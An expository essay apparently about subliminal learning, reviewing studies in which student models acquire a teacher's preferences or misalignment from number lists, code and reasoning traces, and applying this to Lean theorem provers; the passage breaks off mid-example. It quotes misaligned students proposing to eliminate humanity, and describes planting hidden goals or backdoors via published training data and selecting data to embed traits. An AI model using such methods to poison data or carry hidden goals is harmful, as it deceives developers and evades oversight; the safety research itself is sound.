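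## Can a trait pass through data whose content is unrelated to it?

Even if a developer removed every descriptive name from AlphaProof's translated statements and trained a prover on them from random weights, a language model would still have written the statements. The way that model translates might pass some of its traits to the prover.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a student language model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data the teacher generated, even when the content of the data has nothing to do with the trait. They call this subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a model came to prefer owls after training on lists of numbers that an owl-loving model had written. They released the study in July 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026.

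### The owl experiment

The experiment has five steps:

1. The experimenters give a language model a trait. The simplest way is a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every conversation, which tells the model that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to write sequences of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384.
3. A program discards every answer that breaks a strict format, so no words remain.
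4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences, without the system prompt. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

A student based on GPT-4.1 named its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, gave the same answer 12% of the time. Fine-tuning a chatbot on nothing but numbers could easily disturb its answers about animals, but both students had that training, so the difference between them must come from the teacher's preference.

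Other researchers have repeated the experiment with open-weight models. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, used a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and a teacher that preferred cats. They collected 2,000 answers from each model.

| Model | Chose "cat" |
|---|---|
| Original model | 3.1% |
| Student of a teacher with no preference | 2.9% |
| Student of the cat-loving teacher | 91.1% |

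This student chose cats about as often as its teacher did. Some other animals transfer weakly or not at all.

### Misalignment, code and reasoning traces

A fondness for owls is harmless, so Cloud and colleagues also tried a misaligned teacher, one whose answers show hostile or harmful aims. They made it by training a model to write insecure code. A separate press release from Nature Asia (2026) describes research suggesting that training a model to behave badly in one task encourages bad behaviour in others, though nobody yet knows how the behaviour spreads.

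The misaligned teacher also wrote numbers, and the student became misaligned even though the experimenters removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* gives examples of what misaligned students wrote. One student, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed to end suffering by eliminating humanity. The headline quotes an answer to a user who had had enough of her husband. These examples do not show how common such answers were.

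In other versions, the teacher wrote code or chains of thought for mathematics problems. Both resemble a prover's training data much more than lists of numbers do. The preference for an animal or tree also passed through code. Cloud and colleagues kept only the chains of thought that reached the correct answer and contained nothing misaligned. A student trained on the misaligned teacher's chains of thought still became misaligned, while students trained on those from aligned teachers did not.

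So filtering for correctness did not stop the transfer, which is relevant to expert iteration because it also filters for correctness. The number experiments are still cleaner evidence of a hidden signal, because three-digit numbers can convey much less tone than the English prose of a chain of thought. A filter that looks for misaligned passages might miss a slightly callous tone that runs through all the chains of thought.

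The kind of text the teacher writes also seems to affect how strongly a trait is transmitted. When Li and colleagues had the cat-loving teacher produce gibberish instead of numbers, its student chose cats 63.1% of the time. When the teacher answered medical questions, the figure was 34.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that text with fewer constraints on its meaning exposes more of the teacher. If they are right, Lean proofs might transmit less than random numbers do, because the kernel rejects most strings of symbols. But three kinds of prompt and one preference are limited evidence, and 34.3% is still more than ten times the original model's rate.

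### Is there a message in the numbers?

As an invented example of a hidden signal, suppose that after 285, the original model writes a number in the five hundreds 20% of the time and the owl-loving teacher does so 21% of the time. Nobody could detect this difference in a single list. In 10,000 lists, though, the teacher would write about 2,100 such numbers and the original model about 2,000. Chance alone would usually move the count by only about 40. A student trained on all the teacher's lists could learn this difference, along with thousands of others like it.

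Cloud and colleagues looked for a more readable message in the data and did not find one. They asked language models to classify the data by trait, which did not work reliably. They put examples of the data into a model's prompt instead of training on them, since a model that could understand a message in the numbers should have been able to respond to it there. This did not reliably reveal the trait either. They also read many of the examples themselves, with no more success.

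Changing the student's base model gives stronger evidence. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed its preference to students based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not to students based on Qwen2.5. If the teacher had favoured numbers that people associate with owls, the Qwen student should have been able to learn the association too. Transfer also failed between most of the GPT models. It worked between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think developers trained from the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights. Some of these comparisons may have used as few as five runs, each with a different animal, so they could have missed a small effect, but they do show that transfer between different base models is much weaker.

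Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for Nature, compared the effect to a class in underwater basket weaving whose professor talks only about baskets but drinks and gambles in private. Some of the students later become addicted to alcohol and gambling. The comparison conveys how odd the result is but leaves out the shared base model. It would be more accurate if the only students affected were those who had been exact copies of the professor before the professor started drinking and gambling.

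The need for a shared base model limits accidental transfer, but an attacker could work around it. Hollinsworth told Live Science that somebody could give a model a malicious hidden goal, use the model to generate useful training data, and publish the data. If other people fine-tuned the same base model on that data, their models might acquire the goal.

### Why the student moves towards the teacher

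The invented example explains how a student could learn its teacher's habits with numbers, but not why the student would also start to like owls. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that gives part of the answer. If a student and teacher began with the same weights, one sufficiently small step of training on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument in a few lines. It is simplest for a student that minimises squared error. Write θ₀ for the weights that both models start with, and suppose that training has moved the teacher to θ₀ + *d*, where *d* is a small change. Let *f*(θ) be the outputs of a network with weights θ on the inputs the student will see. The Jacobian *J* is a table that shows how fast each output changes as each weight changes, measured at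 θ₀. For a small *d*, the teacher's outputs are

*f*(θ₀ + *d*) ≈ *f*(θ₀) + *Jd*.

The student starts at θ₀ and tries to reduce half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's:

½ ‖*f*(θ) − *f*(θ₀ + *d*)‖².

Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that reduces this error fastest. At θ₀, that direction is

*J*ᵀ[*f*(θ₀ + *d*) − *f*(θ₀)] ≈ *J*ᵀ*Jd*,

where *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, take its inner product with *d*, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. A positive answer means that the two point in broadly the same direction. Here it is

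*d* · (*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = (*Jd*) · (*Jd*) = ‖*Jd*‖².

A squared length cannot be negative, so the first step never points away from the teacher. It points at least partly towards the teacher unless *Jd* is zero, in which case the teacher's change has no visible effect on these outputs.

The calculation doesn't depend on what the inputs are about, so they could be requests for numbers, medical questions or random noise. It does require both models to start from the same weights, because the difference between their outputs has to come from *d* alone and *J* has to describe both networks. If the starting weights are unrelated, the same weight may have quite different effects in the two networks, so adjusting one to imitate the other's outputs won't necessarily recreate the change that gave the teacher its trait.

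### What the theorem does not prove

A network with two weights shows how weak the guarantee is. The teacher and student both start with both weights at 0, and training moves the teacher's to 0.3 and −0.1. The student has to match one output, which equals the first weight plus twice the second. The teacher's output is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, while the student's is 0.

In this case *J* is (1, 2), and the student's first step is proportional to (0.1, 0.2). Its inner product with the teacher's change is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, which is positive, as the theorem requires. But the student's second weight went up, while the teacher's went down. If the teacher's preference for owls depends on the second weight, this step weakens the student's preference for them. The theorem applies to the weights as a whole and doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer.

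Now suppose the student must also match a second output, equal to the first weight minus the second. The teacher's value for it is 0.4, and the student's first step becomes proportional to (0.5, −0.2). Both weights now move in the right direction. The second output is as unrelated to owls as the first, but having to match both leaves the student fewer ways to imitate the teacher without becoming more like it. Training on a large and varied set of outputs should have a similar effect.

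The theorem also covers only one small step, while real training takes thousands of steps. As the student's weights change, so does *J*, and a later step may point away from the teacher. Zhang and Chen call the theorem local for this reason. In their experiments, students learned more from teachers that had moved further from the shared start, until the teacher was too far away for its outputs to guide the student along the path it had taken.

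In the owl experiment, the teacher gets its preference from a system prompt, so its weights are exactly the same as the original model's. This makes *d* zero, and the theorem does not strictly apply. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to close this gap. It reports that the system prompt acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations. Fine-tuning the student then changes its weights in a way that adds a similar vector. Cloud and colleagues also obtained the effect with teachers that acquired a preference through fine-tuning, where *d* is not zero.

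The other gap is that the theorem describes plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues found did not transfer traits between language models. The transfer needed an adaptive optimiser, a training method that scales the step separately for each weight. The theorem gives a good reason to expect the student to move some way towards the teacher, but it does not fully explain what happens in language models.

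### Learning to read digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier. This matters because the student gained a skill, which is closer to knowledge than a favourite animal is.

The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs, one for each digit, plus a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher starts with random weights and learns to classify the digits from labelled images. Nobody trains its extra outputs directly, but they change because they share inner layers with the digit outputs.

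The student starts with the same random weights as the teacher did. It learns to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Its training includes no handwritten digits, no labels and none of the teacher's ten digit outputs. The experimenters then show it real digits and read its own ten digit outputs.

Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this 100 times with three extra outputs in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The students classified 55% of the test digits correctly on average, where guessing would give about 10%. Individual students ranged from 26% to 76%. Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment under several conditions to find out what the transfer requires.

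| Student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Same start, training only the shared inner layers | 73.1% |
| Same start, training only the weights of the extra outputs | 8.4% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |

The table shows how the skill passes from teacher to student. Learning to read digits changed the teacher's inner layers, which altered its extra outputs. Training the student to match those outputs changed its inner layers in a similar way. The weights connecting the student's inner layers to its ten digit outputs stayed at the teacher's starting values, so they could make use of the changed layers. Training a student with different starting weights to match the extra outputs does not improve its digit reading.

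Accuracy rose steeply as Li and colleagues added extra outputs, then levelled off somewhere between five and ten. The best students reached about 83%. The rise fits the two-weight example, where a second output removed some of the ways a student could match the teacher without resembling it.

Kitkana and Arora also tested whether the theorem's explanation still holds after many steps of training. At each step, they compared the direction that would improve the match to the teacher's extra outputs with the direction that would improve digit recognition. The two directions were aligned on about 78% of steps, but only slightly. The average alignment was 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

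They then removed the small part of each training step that improved digit reading. Accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the extra outputs just as well as before. This is strong evidence that the slight agreement, which adds up over training, causes the transfer. A student can therefore imitate the teacher's extra outputs almost perfectly without learning anything about digits. It learns to read digits because of the particular steps that ordinary training takes.

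In an older experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a student learned to recognise the digit 3 without seeing any examples of it, by matching a teacher's digit outputs on images of the other nine digits. Those outputs are about digits, and the score that a teacher gives to "3" for an untidy 8 reveals something about what a 3 looks like. Random noise and meaningless outputs don't provide this kind of information.

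### Are facts different from traits?

In the owl experiment, the student already knew what owls were before training on numbers, and the training changed only how often it named them as a favourite. The misaligned students likewise drew on ideas about murder and world domination that were already in their weights. In both cases, training changed how a model used knowledge it already had, so these results do not show that a student can acquire new facts.

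A preference also takes very little information to transmit. Choosing one favourite from 128 animals takes 7 bits, whereas matching 200 countries to their capitals from a list of 200 names takes more than 1,200. Experiments on the models' internal activations suggest that preferences are also simple to represent. Blank and colleagues reproduced much of the effect with a single steering vector. When Li and colleagues trained students to match just two to five of the teacher's 3,584 internal values at one layer, chosen at random, the students chose cats 50 to 63% of the time. A large collection of facts probably can't be reduced to a single vector in this way. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the traits they chose were simple and that more complex ones need further research.

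The theorem applies to facts as well as traits. If the teacher learned a thousand facts during training, they all contribute to *d*, and the student's first step has a positive inner product with *d* as a whole. The student could make a little progress on every fact, or progress on a few and none on the rest.

The digit experiment is the best evidence that new knowledge can pass through unrelated data. The student began with random weights and learned to tell a 4 from a 7. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The student received the exact numerical values of the teacher's outputs, about 180,000 of them in each pass through Kitkana and Arora's noise images. A model trained on another model's text normally receives only the words the teacher produced, which reveal much less about the probabilities behind them. Reading digits is also a single skill that depends on fairly few visual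 features, unlike knowing a list of separate facts.

Zhang and Chen tested a trait that was closer to a fact. They first trained a network to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They made the teacher by training a copy further with two clothing labels swapped, so that it called trousers sandals and sandals trousers. The student, another copy of the original network, saw only digits and learned to match only the teacher's ordinary digit outputs. They measured how often the student made the same mistake about clothing.

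In two small convolutional networks, a common design for images, essentially none of the error passed to the student. In a very narrow network of a simpler design, the student made the mistake about 41% as often as the teacher, with a wide margin of error, and wider networks of that design transmitted less. Simulated quantum networks, the paper's main subject, transmitted nearly all of it. The swap changed the teacher's weights but hardly changed its digit outputs, so *Jd* in the derivation contained little trace of it. This suggests that a teacher can fail to pass on knowledge, even to a student with the same starting weights, if the outputs used to train the student depend very little on that knowledge.

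## Would hidden transmission occur in a prover's training pipeline?

In the first experiments, a teacher model that preferred owls wrote numbers for student models to train on. Unlike that teacher, a language model that translates a million problems into Lean may not share a base model with the prover it helps train, and later research suggests that this would make transfer much weaker. The prover may also train on far more data than those students did, which the research suggests would make transfer stronger. None of the experiments described here used Lean, so applying them to provers involves some guesswork.

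### Adapters and full fine-tuning

Many of the experiments on open-weight models trained only a small addition to the student, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains an adapter alongside them. For a table of weights W₀ with *d* rows and *d* columns, the adapted version is

W = W₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*,

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns, and α controls the size of the change. The number *r* is the adapter's rank. If *d* is 3,584, the full table has about 12.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter has 57,344, less than half of one per cent as many. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights.

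Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen students on 10,000 lists of numbers each and varied the LoRA rank. The original model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. Students of a teacher that favored wolves named it in 1.2% at rank 1, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The other animal preferences that transferred showed a similar rise and fall, and the transfer disappeared under full fine-tuning. They concluded that LoRA itself caused the transfer.

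Later results contradict this finding, which would have been reassuring for any prover whose developers train all of its weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026) point out that the earlier experiment used one learning rate for every rank, although small adapters need a larger one. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the rise disappeared and the smallest adapters transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter chose cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

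Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly once the student had 500,000 different lists. Repetition was a poor substitute for new data. After 40 passes through 10,000 lists, students with large adapters still liked cats less than similar students did after two passes through 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can simply memorise a small dataset, but that with enough different examples it becomes simpler to imitate the teacher. They also found that penalising large changes to the weights made transfer stronger, which fits this explanation. (They report each result at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so the percentages show how strong the effect can get, and ordinary training might produce less.)

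Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also obtained transfer when they fully fine-tuned a model with 160 million weights. They used plain gradient descent, so transfer does not always require an adaptive optimiser either, although Blank and colleagues thought it did.

The first DeepSeek-Prover trained on about 8 million proofs, 16 times the number of lists (500,000). At that scale, full fine-tuning can't be relied on to prevent transfer. The comparison is rough, though, because a cat-loving teacher wrote all the lists for the same simple task, while proofs vary widely.

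### Matching prompts

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt. They trained some students with Qwen's default prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and others with "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI". They then tested both groups with both prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the wolf.

| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 |
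|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 36.0% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The 17 to 20% figures in the second row probably come from the ChatGPT prompt itself, since students trained with an empty prompt gave similar answers when tested with the ChatGPT prompt. Using the same prompt in training and testing doesn't guarantee transfer either. With a teacher that favored owls, using the ChatGPT prompt for both had essentially no effect.

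Part of the reason is that the student attaches the preference to words that appeared in every training example. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles by switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen". When they switched it on everywhere except at that word, very little of the effect remained.

Feng and colleagues tested their models with the same default prompt they used in training, so their results do not contradict this finding. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in base models that had never been trained as chatbots, so transfer probably does not always require a system prompt.

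A prover normally gets the same format in training and in use, so a trait attached to that format could be active whenever it writes a proof. Someone testing it for world knowledge might well use a different format, such as a question in plain English. The students in the last row of the table would appear to dislike wolves if tested only with Qwen's prompt, but at rank 8 they chose wolves 97.9% of the time with the other prompt. A sensible test would include the prover's usual prompt and several others.

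### Signals in individual tokens

Two explanations locate the signal in particular tokens. Zur and colleagues proposed that tokens become entangled, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains. A language model chooses among far more tokens than it has internal values to choose with, so raising the probability of one token can also raise the probability of an unrelated one. In their example, making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely, and a prompt containing "087" can make the model favour owls.

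Token entanglement cannot be the whole explanation, because Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer when they trained students only on tokens that were not entangled with the animal. They trace the effect to divergence tokens, the rare tokens at which teachers with different traits would produce different output. Hiding those tokens from the student during training removed most of the transfer.

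Translating a statement into Lean involves many choices through which hidden transmission could occur. A translator can write that *x* is positive as `0 < x` or `x > 0`, which mean the same thing in Lean, and it can put the hypotheses in different orders. The kernel will accept the resulting proofs even if a trait occasionally influences these choices. A program could rewrite every `x > 0` as `0 < x`, and similar rules could remove other differences in style, but no such program would catch differences in which theorems the translator chose to write.

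The signal may also lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced all the numbers in the teacher's lists with random ones that had the same frequencies as the first numbers in the original lists. This preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in their small Pythia models, an open family for studying pretraining, but only 5 to 36% in the larger OLMo models. In earlier experiments on bigger chat models, shuffling a teacher's numbers destroyed most of the effect. The counterpart in Lean would be how often each tactic or library fact appears. Removing a signal carried by those frequencies would mean changing the mixture of proofs as well as their style.

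### Teachers and students with different base models

Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer between most pairs of different models. Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects by training thousands of students under many settings. They counted a student as affected if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Affected students | Median gain among affected students |
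|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row has many more affected students than chance would produce, so transmission does not strictly require a shared base model, but sharing one makes the effect far larger. One student with different starting weights gained 61 points, but this was the largest gain among thousands. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general use of language.

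Blank and colleagues offer a reason why the effect is so much weaker between different models. The steering vector that represents a preference in one model also changes how that model writes numbers, in ways specific to its weights. A student with the same weights can imitate those changes by learning the vector. They found that adding OLMo's own vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen wrote under the same preferences.

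A related effect, phantom transfer, does occur between different models. A teacher model that has been told to love the United Kingdom, for example, answers ordinary instructions in English, and a filter removes any answer that mentions the country. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found that the remaining answers still contain subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models can often detect by reading the answers. Phantom transfer is therefore a case of visible content getting past a filter. This is a reason to delete English comments and reasoning from a prover's training data, even when they seem to be only about mathematics.

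### Students that start from random weights

The safest design considered so far is a prover that starts from random weights and trains on formal data a language model wrote. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), the student models also start from random weights and learn from a model that retains knowledge its outputs don't show. Lee and colleagues pretrained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then used standard unlearning methods to suppress its Korean. Brief training on Korean text restored the ability, as expected from other unlearning research.

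Next, they trained a new network of the same design to match the suppressed model's output probabilities. The new network learned English, but it relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model did. In some cases, it was nearly as slow as a network that had never trained on Korean. They found the same pattern in a second experiment, where the models kept addition and subtraction but lost multiplication and division.

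The quality of the suppression in the teacher affected how easily its students relearned the suppressed skills. In the arithmetic experiment, the best method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. Another method left it with 62% and 6.8%, and students of that teacher relearned more easily.

Lee and colleagues also trained the original model, which knew both languages, to match the outputs of a network that had only ever learned English. Their outputs became almost indistinguishable, yet the original model still relearned Korean quickly, because its weights had kept knowledge of Korean that its outputs no longer showed. A student with fresh weights had no such knowledge to keep, since it received only what the teacher's outputs expressed.

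Training from random weights is expensive, so they developed a compromise in which the student starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

θ(student) = (1 − *a*) θ(suppressed) + *abN*.

Here *N* is random noise, *b* sets its strength, and *a* runs from 0, which leaves the model intact, to 1, which replaces it with noise. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80% as much computation and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

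These results are encouraging for a prover with random starting weights, especially since the students were trained on the teacher's full probabilities and not just its text. But the models were small, and Lee and colleagues measured how fast a student relearned a broad skill, so they could have missed a faint preference. Their teachers had also been trained to suppress the unwanted ability. A translator has not been trained to suppress its knowledge about people, so some of that knowledge could affect its translations.

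Tang and colleagues used Pythia models saved at intervals during 143,000 steps of pretraining as both teachers and students, and trained the students on the teachers' probabilities. After 2,000 steps, a model could already pass a preference for bears to students from later in pretraining, but it acquired almost nothing from later teachers when it was the student. The ability to acquire the preference appeared between 2,000 and 4,000 steps. A network probably needs some representation of bears before unrelated data can give it that preference, and a prover trained only on Lean has no obvious reason to develop one.

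### Which traits can pass through?

Most of these experiments tested one favourite animal, but a teacher may pass on something close to its own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals and measured how the student's probability changed for all 30 answers. For a teacher with trait *z* and a possible answer *z*′, they averaged

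log [probability of *z*′ after training / probability of *z*′ before training]

over ten questions. A teacher that loved emerald, for example, could increase the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own favourite, and in 508 of them an answer from the same group did, such as another shade of green. The measure compares relative gains, so an answer that started out very unlikely could gain the most and still be rare.

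The data in this study included step-by-step solutions to GSM8K word problems and completions of Python programs, which are much closer to a prover's training data than lists of numbers. All the students shared a base model with the teacher and used rank-8 adapters, so the study does not show what would happen in a prover whose base model differs from its teacher's. Related traits rose together in every setting that Zhao and Zhong analysed, so a test for one exact trait could miss related ones. Nief and colleagues had a similar problem when students of teachers with a preference for wolves answered "wolverine", which a test for "wolf" would not count.

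Whether a preference transfers depends partly on how the base model represents it. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and found that they could use a steering vector to predict which ones Qwen students would acquire. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to the original model had no effect, and students did not acquire the preference.

There is some evidence that hidden transmission can carry more complicated things than preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* mentions experiments that transmitted backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger) and a learned ability to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights. A student could not have learned what one particular random network does from pretraining on human text, so this ability is closer to new knowledge than a liking for owls is. Transmitting it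 is still very different from transmitting a set of facts about people to a network that has never read any English.

### How actual provers compare

The table shows how these conditions apply to several provers. "Matching context" means the prover gets the same kind of prompt in training as when it writes proofs.

| Prover | Source of the generated data | Shared base model? | Full or adapter training? | Matching context? |
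|---|---|---|---|---|
| First DeepSeek-Prover | The same model translated, graded and proved | Yes | Undisclosed | Probably |
| AlphaProof | A translator based on Gemini; its own proofs | Apparently not with the translator | Probably full | Yes |
| First Goedel-Prover | Translators based on a Qwen coding model; its own proofs | Not with the translators | Unclear | Probably |
| Self-play Theorem Prover | The same model conjectured and proved | Yes | Unclear | Yes, for each role |
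| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, largest version | DeepSeek-V3 for the reasoning; a smaller prover for the proofs | Yes, with DeepSeek-V3 | Unclear | Probably |
| A new prover with random weights | Any language model | No | Full | Yes |

Xin and colleagues give the batch size (512 examples) and the learning rate for the first DeepSeek-Prover, but they do not say whether they trained all its weights. This may not matter much, because the model was trained on 8 million proofs, and full fine-tuning strongly transferred a preference from half a million lists. AlphaProof's developers pretrained its network themselves, which suggests that they trained all its weights, but this is a guess.

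The first DeepSeek-Prover both writes the statements and trains on the proofs, so it has no separate teacher whose traits it could acquire, even though using the same model for both seems ideal for subliminal learning. The difference *d* between teacher and student in Cloud and colleagues' theorem is therefore zero at the start of each round. Training still changes the model because Lean accepts only some proofs, and this training may help the model keep traits it already has. Any world knowledge that remains came from the inherited weights, and a developer would have to address it there.

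AlphaProof is the reverse case, since its Gemini-based translator certainly had traits and knowledge that the prover lacked, but the prover is a separate network with a different design. Google DeepMind has not said that the two share any starting weights, and it would be surprising if they did. Results on transfer between different models suggest that any transfer of preferences through the 80 million statements would be weak, but they do not rule it out, because nobody has measured such transfer with nearly that much data.

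The largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 comes closest to meeting all the conditions with a teacher that differs from the student. A trait that DeepSeek-V3 acquired in its chatbot training could pass through its written reasoning to the prover, which started from the same base model. However, the team used only hundreds of examples of this reasoning, and even full fine-tuning on 25,800 lists of numbers was not enough to transmit a preference for cats. The reasoning was also in English, so any trait it passed on could have been visible in the text.

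This arrangement could become more common by accident, because many open provers and translators start from Qwen models, and a developer might choose the same one for both jobs without thinking about hidden signals. Using a different model for each job is an easy precaution.

### Models that only select the data

A language model can also influence a prover by choosing its training data, as the graders for the first DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover did. Feng and colleagues describe a method called logit-linear selection, in which the teacher writes none of the data. It starts from existing pairs of answers to a question *p*, where *r*⁺ is the preferred answer and *r*⁻ the rejected one, and gives each pair the score

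[log π(*r*⁺ | *p*, *s*) − log π(*r*⁻ | *p*, *s*)] − [log π(*r*⁺ | *p*) − log π(*r*⁻ | *p*)],

where π is the probability the teacher assigns to an answer and *s* is a system prompt such as "You really love owls". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher considers the two answers equally likely without the prompt, but the preferred one twice as likely with it. The score is then log 2, or about 0.69. Students that train on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the teacher's preference, although the answers came from an existing dataset.

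Someone has to compute these scores on purpose, whereas an ordinary grader only checks whether a statement is good. But the method shows that a set of examples can carry a trait that no single example contains. Filtering translations with a language model might therefore introduce hidden signals, even if people wrote all the translations.

Reinforcement learning can have the same weakness when a language model gives the rewards. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a student acquired a trait from a judge's scores, and that the transfer disappeared when the experiment removed the difference in reward between judges. It also reports that the effect appeared for only some combinations of traits and students. The Lean kernel only checks whether a proof is valid, so a prover rewarded only by the kernel avoids this risk. Adding a language model to reward elegant proofs or faithful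 translations reintroduces it.

### An experiment on Lean data

Lean data might transmit hidden information less effectively than lists of numbers because the kernel rejects invalid proofs, but it might transmit more because proofs are longer and developers use millions of them. An experiment could settle this, and could test for facts as well as preferences.

The experimenters would take two copies of one base model and teach each a different set of 1,000 invented facts about fictional people and a different favourite animal. Both copies would then translate the same million problems into Lean. A program would discard the statements that don't compile, then delete the comments and rename the variables in the rest. A third model with no special training would write all the proofs, so that any difference between the two datasets came from the translations.

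The experimenters would train three kinds of student on each dataset, updating all their weights: one from the same base model as the translators, one from a different base model, and one from random weights. They would test the first two kinds on both sets of facts, using four-choice questions. Random guessing would get about 250 of 1,000 questions right, and chance would usually move that score by only about 14. If a student scored 300 on its own teacher's facts and 250 on the other teacher's, that would be good evidence that knowledge had passed through the Lean statements, especially if the result was repeated with new students.

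Students that started with random weights could not read the questions, so the experimenters could instead measure how quickly they learn, as Lee and colleagues did for Korean. The experimenters would teach each student some English and then both sets of facts. If a student learned its own teacher's facts faster than the other set, its weights probably already held some trace of them.

The favourite animals would show whether the experiment was sensitive enough to detect hidden transmission. If even the students with the same base model as their teacher did not pick up its favourite, Lean statements would seem to carry hidden signals poorly, at least in that quantity. If those students picked up the preference but none of the facts, the main worry would be what a prover is inclined to do, much more than what it knows.

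## What does a machine-checked proof show about the system that wrote it?

An accepted proof contains very little evidence about the knowledge of the system that wrote it, because of how proof checking works. This is also why people can use proofs from systems they do not trust. Testing a prover for knowledge of the world therefore takes questions, retraining and comparisons with other models, though it would be easier to look at the proofs it has already produced.

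### What the kernel decides

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type, much as 7 is a term of the type "natural number". Lean's tactics produce this term, which spells out the proof in full. The kernel takes a term *t* and a statement *T* and checks whether *t* has type *T*. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes this check as the kernel's only operation and says the kernel is about 5,000 lines of C++.

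The result also depends on the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. If *E* stands for all of these, the kernel computes

check(*E*, *T*, *t*) = accept or reject.

A proof checker does not take the author's identity as an input, so it returns the same result for the same file whether a mathematician, a random search or GPT-6 Astra wrote it. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), for example, a language model wrote some of the proofs and a fixed template produced others, and all went through the same check.

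The kernel accepts a proof that relies on any declared axiom, even a false one, so people also have to check which axioms a proof uses. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists three standard ones. They let a proof treat equivalent statements as equal, choose an element from any non-empty type, and treat related objects as equal when forming a quotient. A `sorry` anywhere in the argument shows up as a fourth axiom. The first version of the audit in *Proof-Carrying Evolution* read the list of axioms from the text Lean printed while building the project. A file can print whatever its author likes, so the audit accepted a proof of `False`. A separate program now reads the axioms from the proof itself.

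A random search almost never proves a hard theorem, so an accepted proof of one suggests that a capable system wrote it. In 2026 it also suggests that a language model trained on human text was involved, because nearly all the leading provers include one. But this second inference depends on knowing how people build provers. The kernel would also accept proofs from an equally strong prover trained from random weights on formal data alone.

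### Renaming the variables in an AlphaProof proof

Hubert and colleagues published AlphaProof's solution to a 2016 Putnam problem about an integral. One step contains this fragment:

```lean
fun and m =>by rw [one_sub_div m.1.ne']
```

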